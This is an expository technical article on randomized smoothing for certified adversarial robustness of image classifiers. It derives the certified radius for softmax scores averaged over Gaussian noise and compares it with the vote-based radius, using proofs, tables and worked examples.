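# Soft Randomized Smoothing: A Differentiable Certified Radius from Softmax Outputs Averaged over Gaussian Noise

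## Certifying a classifier by majority vote under Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. It runs the classifier, usually a neural network for images, on many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added and returns the class predicted most often. From the vote shares, one can compute a distance within which no change to the input alters the answer. Soft randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it averages the network's class probabilities instead of counting votes, so that training can increase this distance directly. Much of its theory carries over from the vote-based version.

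### Attacks, defences and proofs

A neural network classifier computes a real number, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If u_c is the logit of class c, the probability of c is exp(βu_c) divided by the sum of exp(βu_j) over all classes j, where β is the inverse temperature. A larger β gives sharper probabilities but does not change which class is most probable. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at β = 1, and 0.98, 0.02 and nearly 0 at β = 4.

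An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ that an attacker adds to a correctly classified input x so that the network misclassifies x + δ. Its size throughout is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps (the full range) or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

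Testing defences against the attacks known at the time has a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without proofs that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven appeared strong because they left attackers without a usable gradient of the network's loss, which the usual attacks follow to find a harmful perturbation. The harmful perturbations still existed, and attacks that worked around the missing gradient defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Athalye and his co-authors also pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

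For a given input, a certified defence produces a number called the certified radius and a proof that no perturbation shorter than this changes the classifier's answer. The true distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer may be larger, but it is very hard to compute for a deep network, so the practical goal is a proven lower bound. In 2019 most methods for proving such a bound did not work on large networks. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact verification had not been scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

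### The hard smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the ordinary network the base classifier f, and let ε be a noise vector whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The hard smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output on a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c).

Write p_A for the probability of the leading class and p_B for that of the runner-up. These are the vote shares that would emerge from infinitely many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at x + δ as at x for every perturbation δ shorter than

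R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ maps a probability back to the threshold t. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat" and 10% as "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64, and no shorter perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates, so a typical noise vector with σ = 0.5 has length 194, about 300 times the radius. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares can't change much. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the base classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the perturbation.

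The theorem holds for any base classifier, whatever its architecture or smoothness, so it scales to networks that other methods cannot handle. It also holds when a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B replace the exact values. Cohen and colleagues showed that the radius R is tight. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with vote shares of exactly p_A and p_B gives a smoothed classifier whose prediction changes, so no one can certify a larger radius from these shares alone.

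R is tight over all possible base classifiers, but it can be loose for a particular one. For a linear classifier with two classes, R equals the true distance to the decision boundary. But there is also a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, even though the formula certifies a radius as close to zero as one likes. A small radius is therefore weak evidence that an attack exists.

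Most papers use the simpler one-score radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). It follows from the two-score radius by replacing p_B with its upper limit, 1 − p_A, since the vote shares cannot sum to more than 1. The two formulas agree in the cat-and-dog example but differ when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2, the two-score radius is about 0.15, while the one-score radius is negative, so no radius can be certified with it. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) favours the two-score version for this reason, and adds that the difference matters more at large σ, where votes spread more widely.

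### From a vote count to a certificate

No one can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so certification relies on sampling. CERTIFY, the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, first runs the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies of the input (100 in their experiments) and takes the most frequent class as its candidate. It then draws a new, much larger batch of size n and counts the votes for that candidate. The batches must be separate because the candidate leads the first one partly by luck, so estimating its share from the same votes would tend to give too high a value.

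The standard way to turn this count into a lower bound on p_A is the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934. It treats each noisy copy as a coin toss that lands heads with unknown probability p. For any p, one can compute the probability that n tosses give at least as many heads as were observed. The bound is the smallest p for which this probability is at least α, a failure probability fixed in advance and almost always set to 0.001. Over repeated runs, the bound exceeds the true p_A at most a fraction α of the time.

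If the limit is above one half, CERTIFY returns the candidate class and the one-score radius, computed with the limit in place of p_A. Otherwise it abstains. With probability at least 1 − α over the random draws, any class and radius it returns are correct for the smoothed classifier. This holds even if the first batch picks the wrong class, because a class that is not the true leader has a share of at most one half, so its limit exceeds one half with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues used the one-score radius because, in their experience, votes that miss the leading class tend to go to a single runner-up, so this radius loses little.

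In the earlier example, 90,000 "cat" votes out of 100,000 give a limit of about 0.897 and a radius of 0.63, compared with the ideal 0.64. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the limit drops to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

That loss is too modest to explain why n = 100,000 became the convention. The reason is that the number of samples limits the radius on inputs where the network is nearly always right. If all n votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson limit is α^(1/n), and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) even if the true p_A is exactly 1. At α = 0.001 this ceiling is 1.5σ for 100 samples, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in n raises the ceiling by less than the one before, but large radii cannot be certified without it.

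Certification takes a lot of computation. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, and they certified 500 images from the test set rather than all of it. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds per image, the smoothed classifier reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet and abstained on 12% of images. In 2026, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues still reported in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that a certificate typically takes tens of thousands of network runs per input.

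Some of this sampling looks avoidable. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that cutting n by one or two orders of magnitude commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20% at the same confidence. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, tightens the confidence bound. Because n samples give only n + 1 possible counts, the Clopper–Pearson limit cannot fail at a rate of exactly α for every p, so it is conservative. Voráček adds a random number to the calculation, which makes the failure rate exactly α and gives strictly stronger certificates. The gain is largest where p_A is close to 1.

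### Measuring robustness, and the choice of σ

Each certificate applies to one input, so researchers compare classifiers by certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, apart from abstentions. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, so Cohen and colleagues call their measured figure "approximate", but they found the correction for this negligible at small α.

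The average certified radius, or ACR, condenses the whole curve into one number. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counting as zero, and it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, report both measures for the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which share one architecture and differ in σ:

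| Certified accuracy at radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 46% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 37% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 29% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 19% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| ACR | 0.470 | 0.720 | 0.863 |

The zeros come from the limit that sampling puts on the certified radius. At σ = 0.25 and n = 100,000, no input can have a certified radius above 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95, even if the network gives every noisy copy the same label. Raising σ raises this limit in proportion, and it would raise every radius in proportion if the vote shares stayed fixed. But heavier noise destroys more of the image, so the network misclassifies more of the noisy copies and accuracy at small radii falls. At σ = 1.00, the classifier certifies some inputs at radius 3 but classifies fewer than half of the unperturbed photographs correctly.

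Better networks have not removed the trade-off. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested a modern pretrained classifier preceded by a denoising model on CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 samples per image. At σ = 0.25, it classified 86.6% of unperturbed images correctly but certified none at radius 1.0. At σ = 1.0, it classified only 48.0% correctly but certified 19.3% at that radius. They also found that the σ giving the largest radius varies considerably between images, so any single σ suits some images badly.

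ACR rises with σ in the table, but that is not a plain improvement. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should drop the measure. Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1, so at σ = 1 raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to ACR as raising the radius of a hard input from 0 to 0.76. Their example is a test set with two equally common classes and a classifier that always predicts the first. It is wrong on half the inputs, but at n = 100,000 and σ = 1 its ACR is about 1.9, while a classifier with p_A = 0.9 on every input gets about 1.3. A measure that ranks the constant classifier higher is hard to defend, and a reported gain in ACR means little without the accuracy curve.

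### What is left for training

The theorem and the procedure take the base classifier as given, so the strength of the certificate depends on the network's accuracy on noisy images. A network trained only on clean images is unlikely to classify noisy ones well, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. They used the ordinary classification loss and suspected that a better training method was possible. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) kept the certification procedure and the architectures but trained the network on noisy versions of inputs that they had perturbed to fool the smoothed classifier. Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

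Their method still tries to enlarge the radius indirectly, through attacks that are slow to compute. Since the radius has an explicit formula, a more direct approach is to maximise it in the training objective. But the formula depends on the vote count, which has no useful gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Zhai and colleagues therefore replaced votes with averaged softmax scores, so that they could train a network to have a larger certified radius.

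## The certified radius of averaged softmax scores

Averaging the softmax probabilities keeps information about the network's confidence that a vote count discards. In a vote count, a noisy copy that the network classifies as "cat" with probability 0.51 counts as much as one it classifies as "cat" with probability 0.99. The radius formula is the same for both methods.

### Definition and theorem

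Write q_c(x) for the softmax probability that the base classifier gives to class c at input x, for some fixed inverse temperature β. With the same Gaussian noise ε as before, the averaged score of class c is

z_c(x) = E[q_c(x + ε)],

the mean of q_c over infinitely many noisy copies of x. The soft smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest averaged score. Call that class A, its score z_A, and the second-largest score z_B.

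Zhai and colleagues proved that the soft smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ for every perturbation δ shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(z_A) − Φ⁻¹(z_B)).

This is the two-score radius from the vote-based theorem, with averaged scores in place of vote shares. If σ = 0.5, z_A = 0.80 and z_B = 0.15, then R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) ≈ 0.47. Zhai and colleagues state the theorem for correctly classified inputs because they count the radius of a misclassified input as zero, but the proof does not use the true label.

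The guarantee applies to the soft smoothed classifier. The hard smoothed classifier built from the same network may return a different class at x, and it needs its own certificate.

### How fast an averaged score can change

A network's output can jump when its input moves by a tiny amount, but its average over Gaussian noise cannot. Salman and colleagues put a precise limit on the change. Take any function h whose values lie between 0 and 1, and let H(x) = E[h(x + ε)] be its average. Their lemma is that

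|Φ⁻¹(H(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(H(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. In other words, Φ⁻¹(H) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, a property that mathematicians call being 1/σ-Lipschitz. If the average is 0.9 at some input, moving the input by a distance σ can lower it to Φ(1.28 − 1) ≈ 0.61 at worst. An average of 0.99 can fall only to 0.91.

It is enough to prove the result for σ = 1, because measuring distances in units of σ reduces any other case to this one.

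Start with the slope of H. The average is an integral of h(t) times the Gaussian density centred on x, taken over all points t. The input x enters only through the density, so h itself need not have a derivative. When x moves in the direction of a unit vector u, the density at t changes at a rate of u·(t − x) times its value. The slope of H in the direction u is therefore

E[(u·ε) h(x + ε)].

*Lecture 14* (2019) derives this identity as Stein's lemma. The number s = u·ε is the component of the noise vector ε along u, and it has a standard normal distribution. High values of h make H rise in the direction u where s is positive and fall where s is negative.

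Suppose the average is fixed at H(x) = p, and we want the function h that makes the slope as large as possible. The function h gives each noise vector a weight between 0 and 1, and the mean weight must equal p. The slope is the mean of s times the weight, so it is largest when the noise vectors with the largest s get weight 1 and the rest get weight 0. The resulting function, h*, equals 1 where s is at least c = −Φ⁻¹(p) and 0 elsewhere, because a standard normal variable exceeds c with probability p. The region where h* equals 1 is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface, which here is perpendicular to u.

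To see that no other h does better, compare the two slopes. Since h and h* have the same mean, subtracting the constant c from s leaves the difference unchanged:

E[s h*] − E[s h] = E[(s − c)(h* − h)].

Where s is at least c, h* equals 1, so neither factor on the right is negative. Where s is below c, h* equals 0, so neither factor is positive. Their product is therefore never negative, so the half-space has the larger slope. Salman and colleagues make the same argument by moving weight from noise vectors with a small s to noise vectors with a larger s, which always raises the slope.

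For the half-space, the slope is the integral of s φ(s) from c upwards, where φ is the standard normal density. This integral equals φ(c), which is the same as φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so an averaged score of p can change at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) per unit of distance. Dividing by σ gives the limit for general σ, which is 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ at p = 0.99.

The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the reciprocal of this limit. By the chain rule, Φ⁻¹(H) has a slope of at most 1 in every direction at every input. Integrating the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ gives the lemma. The radius uses Φ⁻¹ because this rescaling makes the worst-case slope the same at every value of the average.

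### From the lemma to the radius

The lemma applies to each class separately, with q_c in the role of h. After a perturbation δ, the leading class keeps a score of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(z_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). Every rival starts at z_B or below, so its score is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(z_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The leader can lose its place only if these two limits meet, which requires

Φ⁻¹(z_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(z_B) + ‖δ‖/σ.

Solving for the length of δ gives ‖δ‖ ≥ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(z_A) − Φ⁻¹(z_B)), where the right-hand side is R. The factor of one half appears because the leader's score may fall while the rival's rises. In the example with scores of 0.80 and 0.15, the two limits meet at a score of about 0.46. The upper limit covers every rival, so the class that overtakes the leader need not be the runner-up at x.

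### Why softness costs nothing

The proof uses only the fact that h stays between 0 and 1, so h can take intermediate values. Voting is the special case in which h equals 1 when the network picks the class and 0 otherwise, so the average of h is the vote share. Cohen and colleagues note in their paper that their theorem follows from the lemma in this way.

The certificate for votes also implies the lemma for averaged scores. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved the lemma this way, independently of Salman and colleagues. They treated the score h(x + ε) as the probability that a random classifier votes for the class at that noisy copy. The classifier's overall vote share is then H(x), the averaged score. Cohen and colleagues had already covered random base classifiers, so their argument about votes applies directly.

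The same trick works for all classes at once. If the base classifier draws its label at random according to its softmax probabilities, instead of returning the most probable class, its vote shares are exactly the averaged scores z_c. The soft theorem is then the vote-based theorem applied to this random classifier, so the two radii have the same formula.

The two-score radius relies on the scores staying between 0 and 1. Raw logits have no upper or lower limit, so their averages can change arbitrarily fast, and a gap between two averaged logits does not certify a radius by itself. The scores do not need to sum to 1, however, and Levine and colleagues used the result for saliency maps, where they don't. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the network's prediction.

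Their experiments also show that the same formula can give very different radii for soft and hard scores. On ImageNet, averaging the raw saliency scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, gave certificates too weak to use. Setting the largest scores to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging gave useful certificates. An intermediate version, which set only the top 1% to 1 and kept graded values below that, did almost as well. Averages that lie close together give small radii. Softmax scores have the same weakness when β is small, and it fades as β grows.

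### In what sense the radius is tight

As with vote shares, R is the largest radius that can be certified from z_A and z_B alone. Cohen and colleagues proved this for votes with a base classifier built from two half-spaces. In the example with σ = 0.5, this classifier returns A up to 0.84σ, the rival B from 1.04σ onwards, and other classes in between, with distances measured from x in the direction of the perturbation. Gaussian noise centred on x then gives A a share of 0.80 and B a share of 0.15. Moving the centre by R = 0.94σ in that direction puts it midway between the two boundaries, where A and B have equal shares, and any further movement puts B ahead.

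This worst-case function gives each class a score of 0 or 1 everywhere. A softmax with finite logits never reaches 0 or 1, but it can get arbitrarily close if the logits are steep enough. So considering only softmax networks does not improve the radius either, unless one knows more about the network.

The radius can still be loose for a particular network, as it can with votes. A two-class network that outputs 0.8 and 0.2 at every input never changes its smoothed answer, yet the theorem certifies only 0.84σ, because a worst-case network whose output jumps from 0 to 1 can have the same two averages. A limit on how fast the network's own output changes rules out such a jump, and *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses such a limit to obtain a larger radius.

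### Comparison with a linear bound

Salman and colleagues also give a simpler lemma, which limits the change in the average H itself. Since h is at most 1, the slope E[s h] cannot exceed the mean of |s|, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for a standard normal variable. For general σ, the average therefore changes by at most 0.80/σ per unit of distance. The leader and its rival can close a gap of z_A − z_B only over a distance of

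σ(z_A − z_B)/(2√(2/π)) ≈ 0.63σ(z_A − z_B).

This linear bound needs no rearrangement argument, but it gives much smaller radii. Both columns of radii below are in units of σ:

| z_A | z_B | Linear bound | Two-score radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 3.09 |

The difference is largest when the leading score is close to 1. The linear bound certifies a radius of at most 0.63σ, however confident the network is, while the two-score radius grows without limit as z_A approaches 1 and z_B approaches 0. Salman and colleagues cite this as the advantage of their stronger lemma.

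They also remark that the two lemmas give the same guarantee for small gaps, but this is not quite right with the constant they use. In the first row, the linear bound is half the two-score radius. Most of that difference comes from carelessly using the mean of |s| to limit the slope. That limit would be right for a function that ranges from −1 to 1, but h cannot be negative, so the slope is at most the mean of the positive part of s, which is 0.40. With that constant, the linear bound doubles and matches the two-score radius when both scores are near one half.

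The second row has the same gap as the first, 0.04, but a radius five times as large. Averages near 0 change as slowly as averages near 1, which the linear bound does not account for. This matters in problems with many classes, where the leading score may be small and the others even smaller.

### The one-score radius

The one-score radius comes about as it does with votes. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − z_A) = −Φ⁻¹(z_A), replacing z_B with its upper limit 1 − z_A turns the two-score radius into

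σΦ⁻¹(z_A).

A certificate then needs a reliable lower limit on only one number, and Zhai and colleagues use this version in their certification procedure. Compared with the two-score radius, it loses

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(1 − z_A) − Φ⁻¹(z_B)).

With z_A = 0.45 and z_B = 0.10, the two-score radius is 0.58σ. The one-score formula gives −0.13σ, and it cannot certify any prediction with z_A below one half. With z_A = 0.60 and z_B = 0.05, the two-score radius is 0.95σ and the one-score radius is 0.25σ. The relative difference is smaller for confident predictions. At z_A = 0.99 and z_B = 0.002, the two-score radius is 2.60σ and the one-score radius is 2.33σ.

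Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because stray votes tend to go to one runner-up. That reason does not apply to softmax scores, which give every class some probability on every noisy copy. For example, a ten-class network might give "cat" a probability of 0.46 and each other class 0.06, whatever the noise. "Cat" then wins every vote, so the vote share is 1 and only sampling limits the vote-based radius. With the averaged scores, the two-score radius is 0.73σ, while the one-score radius certifies nothing. A sharper softmax makes such cases rarer, but at low β the choice between the two formulas can decide whether an input receives a certificate.

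### Earlier uses of averaged scores

Certificates were based on averaged scores before they were based on vote counts. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) described PixelDP, a defence that adds noise inside a network, averages its softmax scores over many runs, and returns the class with the highest average. When the noise is added directly to the image, this is the soft smoothed classifier, though the certificate was proved differently.

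Differential privacy is a standard for protecting the records in a database. A randomised computation M meets it if a change to one record barely alters the distribution of its outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. In their setting, for any two images x and x′ within a chosen distance L of each other and any set S of outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^κ P(M(x′) ∈ S) + τ,

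where κ and τ are small numbers that depend on the noise. They showed that an average of scores between 0 and 1 inherits the inequality, so that z_c(x) ≤ e^κ z_c(x′) + τ. Their proof writes the average score as an integral, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t, and applies the privacy inequality at each threshold. Like the coin tosses of Levine and colleagues, this reduces a graded score to yes-or-no events.

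The rest follows the pattern of the later proof, with a lower limit for the leader and an upper limit for each rival. No perturbation of length L or less changes the answer if

z_A > e^(2κ) z_B + (1 + e^κ)τ.

For Gaussian noise added to the image, the standard privacy result used by Lecuyer and colleagues gives L = κσ/√(2 ln(1.25/τ)) for κ ≤ 1. At z_A = 0.80 and z_B = 0.20, the best choice of κ and τ certifies a radius of about 0.24σ, compared with 0.84σ for the two-score radius. Because κ cannot exceed 1, the certified radius is at most about 0.57σ, even if the network always gives the same class a score of 1.

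Despite the weaker bound, PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues placed a small network with noise inside it in front of an existing classifier, and one version reached 59% certified accuracy against perturbations shorter than 0.09. Cohen and colleagues later certified 49% accuracy at the much larger radius of 0.5, with a different network.

Salman and colleagues returned to averaged softmax scores in 2019, this time to attack smoothed classifiers. Since a vote count has no useful gradient, they searched for perturbations that lower the averaged softmax score of the correct class. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximising the average of the network's loss over noisy copies. This targets the base classifier under noise, and such attacks had little effect. Salman and colleagues instead averaged the scores first and maximised the loss of that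 average, which targets the smoothed classifier itself. They trained their networks on the resulting perturbations and found that these also worked well against the hard smoothed classifier.

They therefore had both the lemma for functions with values between 0 and 1 and a soft smoothed classifier. But they used the lemma to give a new proof of the vote-based radius, and they certified only the hard smoothed classifier. Zhai and colleagues applied the lemma to the soft classifier to certify it as well.

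## How soft and hard smoothing relate as the softmax sharpens

A single network yields one hard smoothed classifier, and it yields a soft one for each value of β. As β grows, the soft classifiers and their certified radii approach the hard classifier and its certified radius. At any finite β, the soft and hard classifiers can still return different classes for the same image.

### From probabilities to votes

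Start with one noisy copy of the input, and suppose that class A has the largest logit and leads the next one by a gap g. Dividing the softmax formula above and below by exp(βu_A) gives

q_A = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β(u_A − u_j))),

where the sum runs over the other classes j. Each difference u_A − u_j is at least g. With K classes, q_A therefore falls short of 1 by at most (K − 1)exp(−βg), and every other class gets at most exp(−βg). Both quantities vanish as β grows, which leaves a one-hot vector, with 1 for class A and 0 for the rest. This is exactly a vote for A. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the leading probability at β = 16 misses 1 by about one part in nine million.

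The next step is to average over the noise. Pick any threshold t above zero. On noisy copies where the gap is at least t, the softmax score of a class differs from its vote by at most (K − 1)exp(−βt). On the remaining copies the two can differ by at most 1. So for every class c, the averaged score z_c and the vote share p_c satisfy

|z_c − p_c| ≤ (K − 1)exp(−βt) + P(gap < t).

A small enough t makes the second term arbitrarily small, and a large enough β then does the same for the first. With ten classes, β = 16 and t = 0.5, the first term is about 0.003, so the averaged scores differ from the vote shares by at most about 0.003 plus the share of noisy copies whose top two logits are less than 0.5 apart.

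If a single class has the largest vote share, the soft smoothed classifier returns that class once β is large enough, and its radius tends to the vote-based radius because Φ⁻¹ is continuous between 0 and 1. If that class wins every vote, the soft radius grows without limit. If two classes tie for the largest share, the soft radius shrinks to zero, and Cohen and colleagues leave the hard classifier's answer undefined.

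All of this requires that ties between the top logits have probability zero under the noise. Otherwise P(gap < t) does not go to zero as t does. Salman and colleagues state the softmax limit for every vector of logits, without excluding ties. Zhai and colleagues state it "almost everywhere", which assumes that ties occur only on a set of zero volume. This is usually reasonable, but it fails for some networks. If the last hidden layer outputs only zeros throughout a region of positive volume, each logit is constant there, and the two largest constants may be equal. Gaussian noise lands in such a region with positive probability.

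In such a region the softmax gives the tied classes equal probabilities at every β, while hard smoothing must assign each vote to one of them. Suppose A leads outright on 50% of the noisy copies, B leads on 30%, and the two tie on 20%. As β grows, the averaged scores tend to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a radius of 0.25σ. If the base classifier breaks ties in favour of A, the vote shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the radius is 0.52σ. If it breaks them in favour of B, both shares are 0.5 and the radius is zero.

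The limit also holds only at each input separately, and the speed of convergence depends on the input. At any β, two logits that differ by 1/β get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With a gap of 0.01, β must be about 460 for the larger logit's probability to reach 0.99. If most noisy copies of an input have such small logit gaps, its averaged score can be far from its vote share, even at a β that works well for other inputs. No single β guarantees a given accuracy for every input and every network.

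At the other extreme, as β falls to zero, the softmax output becomes uniform for any logits. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this limit in terms of the temperature 1/β, with the softmax responding less to its inputs as the temperature rises. All the averaged scores approach 1/K, so the certified radius shrinks to zero, but the scores still rank the classes. For small β, the probability of class c is approximately 1/K + (β/K)(u_c − ū), where ū is the mean of the logits for that noisy copy, so the soft classifier returns the class with the highest averaged logit. As β grows, soft smoothing moves from averaging logits to counting votes.

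Sparsemax, which returns the probability vector closest to the logits in Euclidean distance, also leads to votes in this way. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) use it alongside softmax in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*. Sparsemax can assign a probability of exactly zero, and it turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0 and 0 without any sharpening. When the logits are multiplied by β, it produces an exact vote once the gap between the top two original logits reaches 1/β. Delattre and colleagues write a separate smoothed classifier for each such function at each temperature.

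### Three networks on which the classifiers disagree

Examples with two classes show how far apart the classifiers can be. With two classes, the score of B is 1 minus the score of A, so the one-score and two-score radii are equal. In each example, the score of A at β = 1 takes one or two values over the noise. A softmax cannot jump between two values, but it can approximate a jump arbitrarily closely.

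Suppose first that the network gives A a score of 0.6 on 55% of the noisy copies and 0.01 on the other 45%. The hard classifier returns A, which wins 55% of the votes, with a radius of 0.13σ. The averaged score of A is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.3345, so B has 0.6655 and the soft classifier returns B with a radius of 0.43σ. Both certificates are correct, so at every point within 0.13σ of the input, the hard classifier returns A and the soft classifier returns B.

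Now let A score 0.99 on 55% of the copies and 0.49 on the rest. The vote share is again 0.55 and the hard radius is 0.13σ. The averaged score is 0.5445 + 0.2205 = 0.765, which gives a soft radius of 0.72σ. The classifiers agree on the class here, but the soft radius is more than five times as large as the hard radius.

Finally, let A score 0.6 on every copy. A wins every vote, so the hard radius is unbounded. The averaged score is 0.6, which gives a soft radius of 0.25σ. Multiplying the logits by β raises the odds of A against B, here 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, to the power β. At β = 16 the odds are 1.5¹⁶ ≈ 657, so the averaged score is 657/658 ≈ 0.9985 and the soft radius is about 2.96σ.

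| Score of A at β = 1 | Hard classifier | Soft, β = 1 | Soft, β = 16 | Soft, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on 55% of copies, 0.01 on 45% | A, 0.13σ | B, 0.43σ | A, 0.12σ | A, 0.13σ |
| 0.99 on 55% of copies, 0.49 on 45% | A, 0.13σ | A, 0.72σ | A, 0.54σ | A, 0.15σ |
| 0.6 on every copy | A, unbounded | A, 0.25σ | A, 2.96σ | A, 8.7σ |

In the first row, the soft classifier switches from B to A at β ≈ 5.7, where its radius passes through zero. The second row converges slowly because the logits of A and B differ by only 0.04 on 45% of the copies. At β = 16, the softmax still gives A a score of 0.35 on those copies, although hard smoothing counts them all as votes for B. In the third row, the soft radius grows roughly with the square root of β and never reaches the hard value.

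Neither radius is always larger. A larger soft radius does not mean a stronger guarantee for the hard classifier, because the soft radius applies to a different function.

### What one certificate implies about the other

In the second example, if the copies with a score of 0.99 fill a half-space, moving the input a distance d in the worst direction changes their share from 0.55 to Φ(0.126 − d/σ). The hard classifier switches to B at d = 0.13σ, while the soft classifier returns A until d = 2.18σ, well beyond its certified radius of 0.72σ. A perturbation of length 0.2σ in that direction therefore changes the hard classifier's answer even though it lies inside the soft certificate.

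The reverse also happens. Let A score 0.51 on 99% of the noisy copies, again those in a half-space, and 0.01 on the remaining 1%. The vote share is 0.99, so the hard radius is 2.33σ. The averaged score is only 0.505, and a perturbation of 0.27σ, well inside the hard radius, is enough to make the soft classifier return B. This is consistent with the soft classifier's own certified radius, which is only 0.013σ.

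So neither radius can stand in for the other. The averaged score does put a floor under the vote share, though. A noisy copy that votes for another class gives A a probability of at most one half, and a copy that votes for A gives it at most 1. Hence z_A ≤ p_A + (1 − p_A)/2, which rearranges to

p_A ≥ 2z_A − 1.

This bound holds at every β and for any number of classes. An averaged score of 0.95 guarantees a vote share of at least 0.90, which gives a hard radius of at least 1.28σ, compared with 1.64σ for the soft classifier. When z_A is below 0.75, the guaranteed vote share is less than one half, and the one-score radius built from it certifies nothing. A high vote share does not guarantee a high averaged score. With two classes, a vote share of 0.99 is compatible with an averaged score barely above 0.495, in which case the soft classifier would return B.

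### Confidence and margin

The two classifiers differ because voting discards the network's confidence on each noisy copy, while averaging discards the vote count. In the first example, 55% of the copies favour A with low confidence and 45% favour B with near certainty, so B's copies contribute more to the average. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, object to voting because it ignores confidence. They describe a two-class network in which 95% of the noisy copies favour the same class, each with very low confidence. The certified radius is large, yet they argue that the label deserves little trust. They are concerned with uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where a decision may depend on how sure the network is.

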